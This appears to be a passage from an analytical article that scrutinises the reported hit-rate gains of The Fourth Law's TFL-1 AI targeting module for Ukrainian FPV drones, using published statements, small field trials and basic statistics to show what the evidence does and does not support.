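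Use of such systems still grew. Zhluktenko says many Ukrainian drones now have a target lock, and LB.ua reported in October that artificial intelligence was being used more in the war, including in drones. Neither gave a figure for the share of drones involved. The forecast was probably wrong, at least on its original timetable, but we can't say by how much without a count of all the competing systems.

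## What the reported hit rates show

The Fourth Law's main claim for TFL-1 is that drones with the module succeed several times as often as drones without it, but the size of the claimed gain varies between announcements. In June 2025, Azhnyuk wrote on LinkedIn that the module made FPV drones two to three times as effective, according to dev.ua. He was announcing a delivery of drones to a marine battalion and cited "what we see from the fields" as evidence. Litnarovych reported that the launch announcement in July put the gain at two to five times. In September, Azhnyuk said two to four times, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*. In 2026, razomua.media attributed the same range to the company but gave only the fourfold figure in its headline.

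The published accounts don't explain why the company's figures changed, though the changes aren't suspicious in themselves, because a company should revise its figures as it collects more data. The accounts also don't all describe the same thing. In July the company said the module raised "mission success", and in September it said "drone strike effectiveness". Neither article defines its term or states whether the company counted every launch or only the drones that locked onto a target.

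Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent in autumn 2025 that a brigade using his products had raised its hit rate from 20% to 80%. The newspaper called the results preliminary and did not name the brigade or say how many drones it had flown. Luck could account for much of the change if the brigade went from 2 hits in 10 flights to 8 in 10, but not if it went from 200 in 1,000 to 800 in 1,000.

DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) repeated the figures in October and credited the gain to the module's ability to follow targets through shadows and tree cover. The Kyiv Independent calls that ability one of the biggest changes in the software, but gives no evidence that it caused the gain.

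### A multiple needs a starting rate

A hit rate cannot exceed 100%, so the largest possible gain depends on the unit's hit rate before it had the module. The table applies the company's multiples to three starting rates: the 10% that Azhnyuk gave for piloted drones in general, the 20% he gave for the unnamed brigade, and the 43% that Jajcay recorded for his own team.

| Hit rate without the module | Twice as many hits | Four times | Five times |
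|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 20% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| 43% | 86% | Impossible | Impossible |

Because a hit rate cannot exceed 100%, a fourfold gain is possible only if the starting rate is 25% or lower, and a fivefold gain only if it is 20% or lower. Even a perfect module could have improved the hit rate of Jajcay's team by a factor of at most 2.3.

Azhnyuk's figures are also hard to reconcile. Going from a 10% hit rate to 80% would be an eightfold gain, more than the company has claimed in any of these announcements. The unnamed brigade may have started with about twice the average unit's hit rate, or Azhnyuk may have counted hits differently in the two cases.

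### What the 58th Brigade said

Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, whose 58th Brigade was the earliest named user, called TFL-1 "a truly effective system" that helps his pilots overcome jamming and strike targets in difficult conditions. Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding* carries his full statement as part of the company's press release. His brigade had used the module for about four months by then, and a serving commander has some reputation to lose by praising equipment that doesn't work. But the company chose to publish his statement, which gives no figures for flights or hits.

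Mex, the pilot from the same brigade who credited AI guidance with his strike on a distant target, spoke to journalists instead. His account in Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025) is better evidence that such guidance can help, though the system may not have been TFL-1. The account still covers only one strike, and a pilot who talks about new equipment will naturally choose one that succeeded.

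### Ten trial launches and twenty strikes

Le Monde's November 2025 report contains the most useful figures, because they come from soldiers and include failures. According to Velhan, who summarises the report, a sceptical frontline unit tried the module in 10 launches. All 10 drones hit their designated targets, including some in "radio shadow", where the control link doesn't reach. The unit then ordered 30 more modules.

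The Nemesis Brigade, which had bought 100 modules, did less well in combat. A pilot with the call sign Jazz said that roughly half of its first 20 strikes succeeded. The engineer Tony pointed out in the same report that soldiers on foot are hard to recognise, which might explain some of the misses, though Velhan doesn't say what the brigade was attacking.

With so few flights, chance could have moved either result a long way. A 95% interval gives the range of true hit rates that are reasonably compatible with what happened:

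| Flights | Hits | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed unit's trial | 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| Nemesis in combat | About 10 of 20 | 50% | 27% to 73% |

The lower end for the trial is 69% because a drone with that hit rate would still hit ten times in a row in about one of every 40 ten-flight trials. The calculation assumes that the flights are independent, but flights by the same crew against the same jammers tend to succeed or fail together, so the true uncertainty is larger.

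Even so, the gap between the two results is probably more than luck. If the drones had been equally likely to hit in both settings, the trial would have had only about a 0.6% chance of getting 10 of the 20 hits. Combat was presumably harder, with stronger jamming and targets that weren't chosen for a test. The trial result may also be known only because it was good. A unit whose first ten drones had missed would probably not have ordered more, and the company would have had little reason to tell a journalist.

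The Nemesis result is also hard to reconcile with 80%. A brigade with a true hit rate of 80% would get 10 or fewer hits in only about one in 400 sets of 20 strikes. Jazz said "roughly half", so he may have been rounding, but even 11 hits would give an interval of 32% to 77%, which is still below 80%. Nemesis may have faced worse conditions than the unnamed brigade, or its crews may have improved after their first 20 strikes.

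The two brigades may also have counted differently. UAS Vision describes the 20 Nemesis strikes as "combat uses", which suggests they include drones that failed before the pilot could lock onto a target. If the unnamed brigade counted only drones that reached a lock, its 80% hit rate and Nemesis's 50% could come from equally good equipment. Comparing all launches without the module with only the locked drones that had it would make any module look far better than it is.

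### How much half would improve on

Le Monde's figures, as Velhan relays them, don't include Nemesis's hit rate before it used the module. If that rate was 20%, the module multiplied the brigade's hits by about 2.5, which is within every range the company has given. Luck would then be an unlikely explanation, because a brigade with a 20% hit rate would get 10 or more hits from 20 strikes only about once in 400 attempts. If the earlier rate was 43%, the same as that of Jajcay's team, the gain was only a factor of about 1.2, and a module that did nothing would have produced a result at least this good about a third of the time.

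The company's range of two to five could be accurate if the module brings every unit to a hit rate of about 50%. A unit that started at 10% would then improve fivefold, and one that started at 25% would improve twofold. This is plausible because the module takes over the part of the flight that requires the most skill. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) lists tiredness, fear and poor training, which don't affect a computer, alongside jamming as reasons piloted drones crash. Units with weak pilots would gain the most, and a team that already hit 43% of the time would gain very little. But this is only a guess that fits the numbers, and one brigade's 20 strikes are too few to test it.

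### The estimate for AI-guided drones in general

Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, gives a widely cited estimate for drones with this kind of guidance from any maker. She writes that the guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, making strikes three to four times more likely to succeed.

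The multiple holds only for the upper starting rate of 20%, from which a rise to 70% or 80% is a gain of three and a half to four times. From 10%, the gain would be seven or eight times. Bondar also writes that one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine. If that means eight or nine drones per hit on average, the starting rate is between 11% and 13%, and the gain is around sixfold. These are rough figures for a very mixed collection of drones, so some disagreement is expected, but a range from fourfold to eightfold means the estimate is only approximate.

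The paper draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, so its hit rates probably reflect what users and sellers told Bondar rather than a controlled trial. The paper's standard for success is also loose. Bondar notes that precision is "not very high" and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius", not at a specific point on the target. Jajcay's 43%, by contrast, counts only drones that struck their intended target and exploded. A near miss can kill soldiers in the open but is much less likely to stop a tank.

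The estimate does not measure TFL-1. CSIS published it in the same month the 58th Brigade began flying drones with the module, so it can hardly reflect much experience with the module. Experience with rival systems was also limited. Of the nearly two million drones Ukraine contracted in 2024, Bondar could confirm AI guidance in only 10,000, though she told Breaking Defense that the real number might be much higher.

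Breaking Defense went further and mistakenly wrote that a million such drones, half of what it expected Ukraine to buy in 2025, would easily mean a twelvefold increase in killing power. If half the drones hit four times as often and the other half hit as often as before, there would be two and a half times as many hits in total.

### Why the same 80% keeps appearing

The 80% figure is older than any reported use of TFL-1. In 2024, GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* gave it as the hit rate that new AI drones could achieve if they succeeded. That November, *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor, described early tests in which AI-guided drones were far more likely to hit. The CSIS estimate followed in March 2025, and the figure for Azhnyuk's brigade followed in the autumn.

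A Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones has since credited the Hornet with a success rate "above 80%", according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. The channel's analysts are unlikely to know about every Hornet that crashed on the way, and they may exaggerate to warn their own side, though they have no obvious reason to flatter a Ukrainian weapon. The Hornet is also a different drone, with a Starlink connection that is much harder to jam.

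The agreement on 80% makes it more plausible that good terminal guidance can reach that rate under favourable conditions, but it adds very little to what we know about TFL-1. The 2024 figure was a hope, and the CSIS estimate drew partly on interviews with manufacturers. People in a small industry also repeat each other's numbers, so the agreement is weaker evidence than several independent measurements would be.

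### Marketing and repeat orders

Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. She told the Kyiv Independent that war is also a business, that sellers need an edge over competitors, and that AI "sounds really cool and sexy". She was talking about the industry in general and did not single out The Fourth Law. Her suspicion also applies to some extent to her own estimate, because some of the people she interviewed were sellers.

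Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that his unit had tested AI targeting and found it "still raw, unfinished tech". He said it performed poorly against moving targets, such as a vehicle crossing uneven ground. He didn't name the system, so his unit may have tested a competitor's product. The soldier in the 10-launch trial, however, said TFL-1 could track a moving target.

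The best reply to Bondar is that units keep buying the modules. Soldiers watch the footage of their own attacks, so they know whether their drones hit. Their budgets are limited, they could buy many other products, and a missed attack can get them killed. A slogan might persuade a unit to buy ten modules, but it is less likely to persuade the unit to buy 30 more after using them. The company also reports that more units now use its products.

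This is good evidence that soldiers find the module useful, but much weaker evidence of how much it raises the hit rate, because the module is so cheap that a small improvement justifies buying it. A $70 module adds about 17% to the price of a $410 drone, so a unit gets more hits for its money if its hit rate rises by more than 17%. That means going from 20% to a little over 23%, or from 43% to just over 50%. If we also count the explosive and the crew's time, which cost the same either way, an even smaller improvement can be enough. A sensible commander would therefore reorder the module even if it fell far short of doubling the hit rate.

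The e-point bonus makes it even easier for a unit to recover the price of its modules. Litnarovych puts the value of a point at about $242. At one extra point per confirmed target, the bonus alone would cover the full price of the modules if 29% of the unit's drones each destroyed a target, even if the modules had not improved its results.

There is also little published evidence of repeat orders. In the published accounts, only the order for 30 modules clearly followed a unit's own test. The growing count of users doesn't distinguish units that reordered from units that tried the module once, and the company has no reason to announce how many stopped using it.

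### The comparison that is missing

The published results lack three things needed to measure how well the module works. The first is the total number of drones launched with it, including those that crashed or lost their link before the pilot could lock on. The second is a description of the jamming, since hitting half of all targets is much more impressive under heavy jamming than under none. The third is a comparison with flights without the module, by the same pilots in the same sector against similar targets.

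The Kyiv Independent describes last-mile targeting as fairly standard on Ukrainian FPV drones, so it also matters which drones TFL-1 is compared with. A comparison with purely piloted drones would show how much terminal guidance helps in general, but a buyer would also want to know whether TFL-1 does better than the simpler locks that competitors sell, which none of the reported multiples show.

If the effect is as big as the company says, a suitable test could be fairly small. To have an 80% chance of confirming a rise in hit rate from 20% to 50%, at the usual standard of statistical significance, a unit would need about 40 flights with the module and 40 without. Nemesis had bought enough modules for that. Confirming a rise from 43% to 50% would take about 800 flights of each kind. The Fourth Law says it has supplied thousands of modules, so there have probably been enough flights for either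 test, if someone recorded the results.

When Vyriy announced the Vyriy-10 with TFL-1 in September 2025, Babenko expected successful strikes to increase as early as the following month. Vyriy had an especially good opportunity to test this because soldiers were already flying large numbers of the same drone without the module, which would have allowed a fairly clean comparison. Neither company appears to have published one. As of early December 2026, there also appears to be no public dataset from a military unit or published official trial.

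Secrecy may be part of the reason. Russian forces could learn from detailed results where the module fails and which kinds of jamming still work, so Ukraine could have excellent data and be keeping it private. The bonus scheme depends on confirmed hits by drones with guidance, so the government should at least have a count of those hits. To calculate a hit rate, it would also need to know how many drones with guidance took off.
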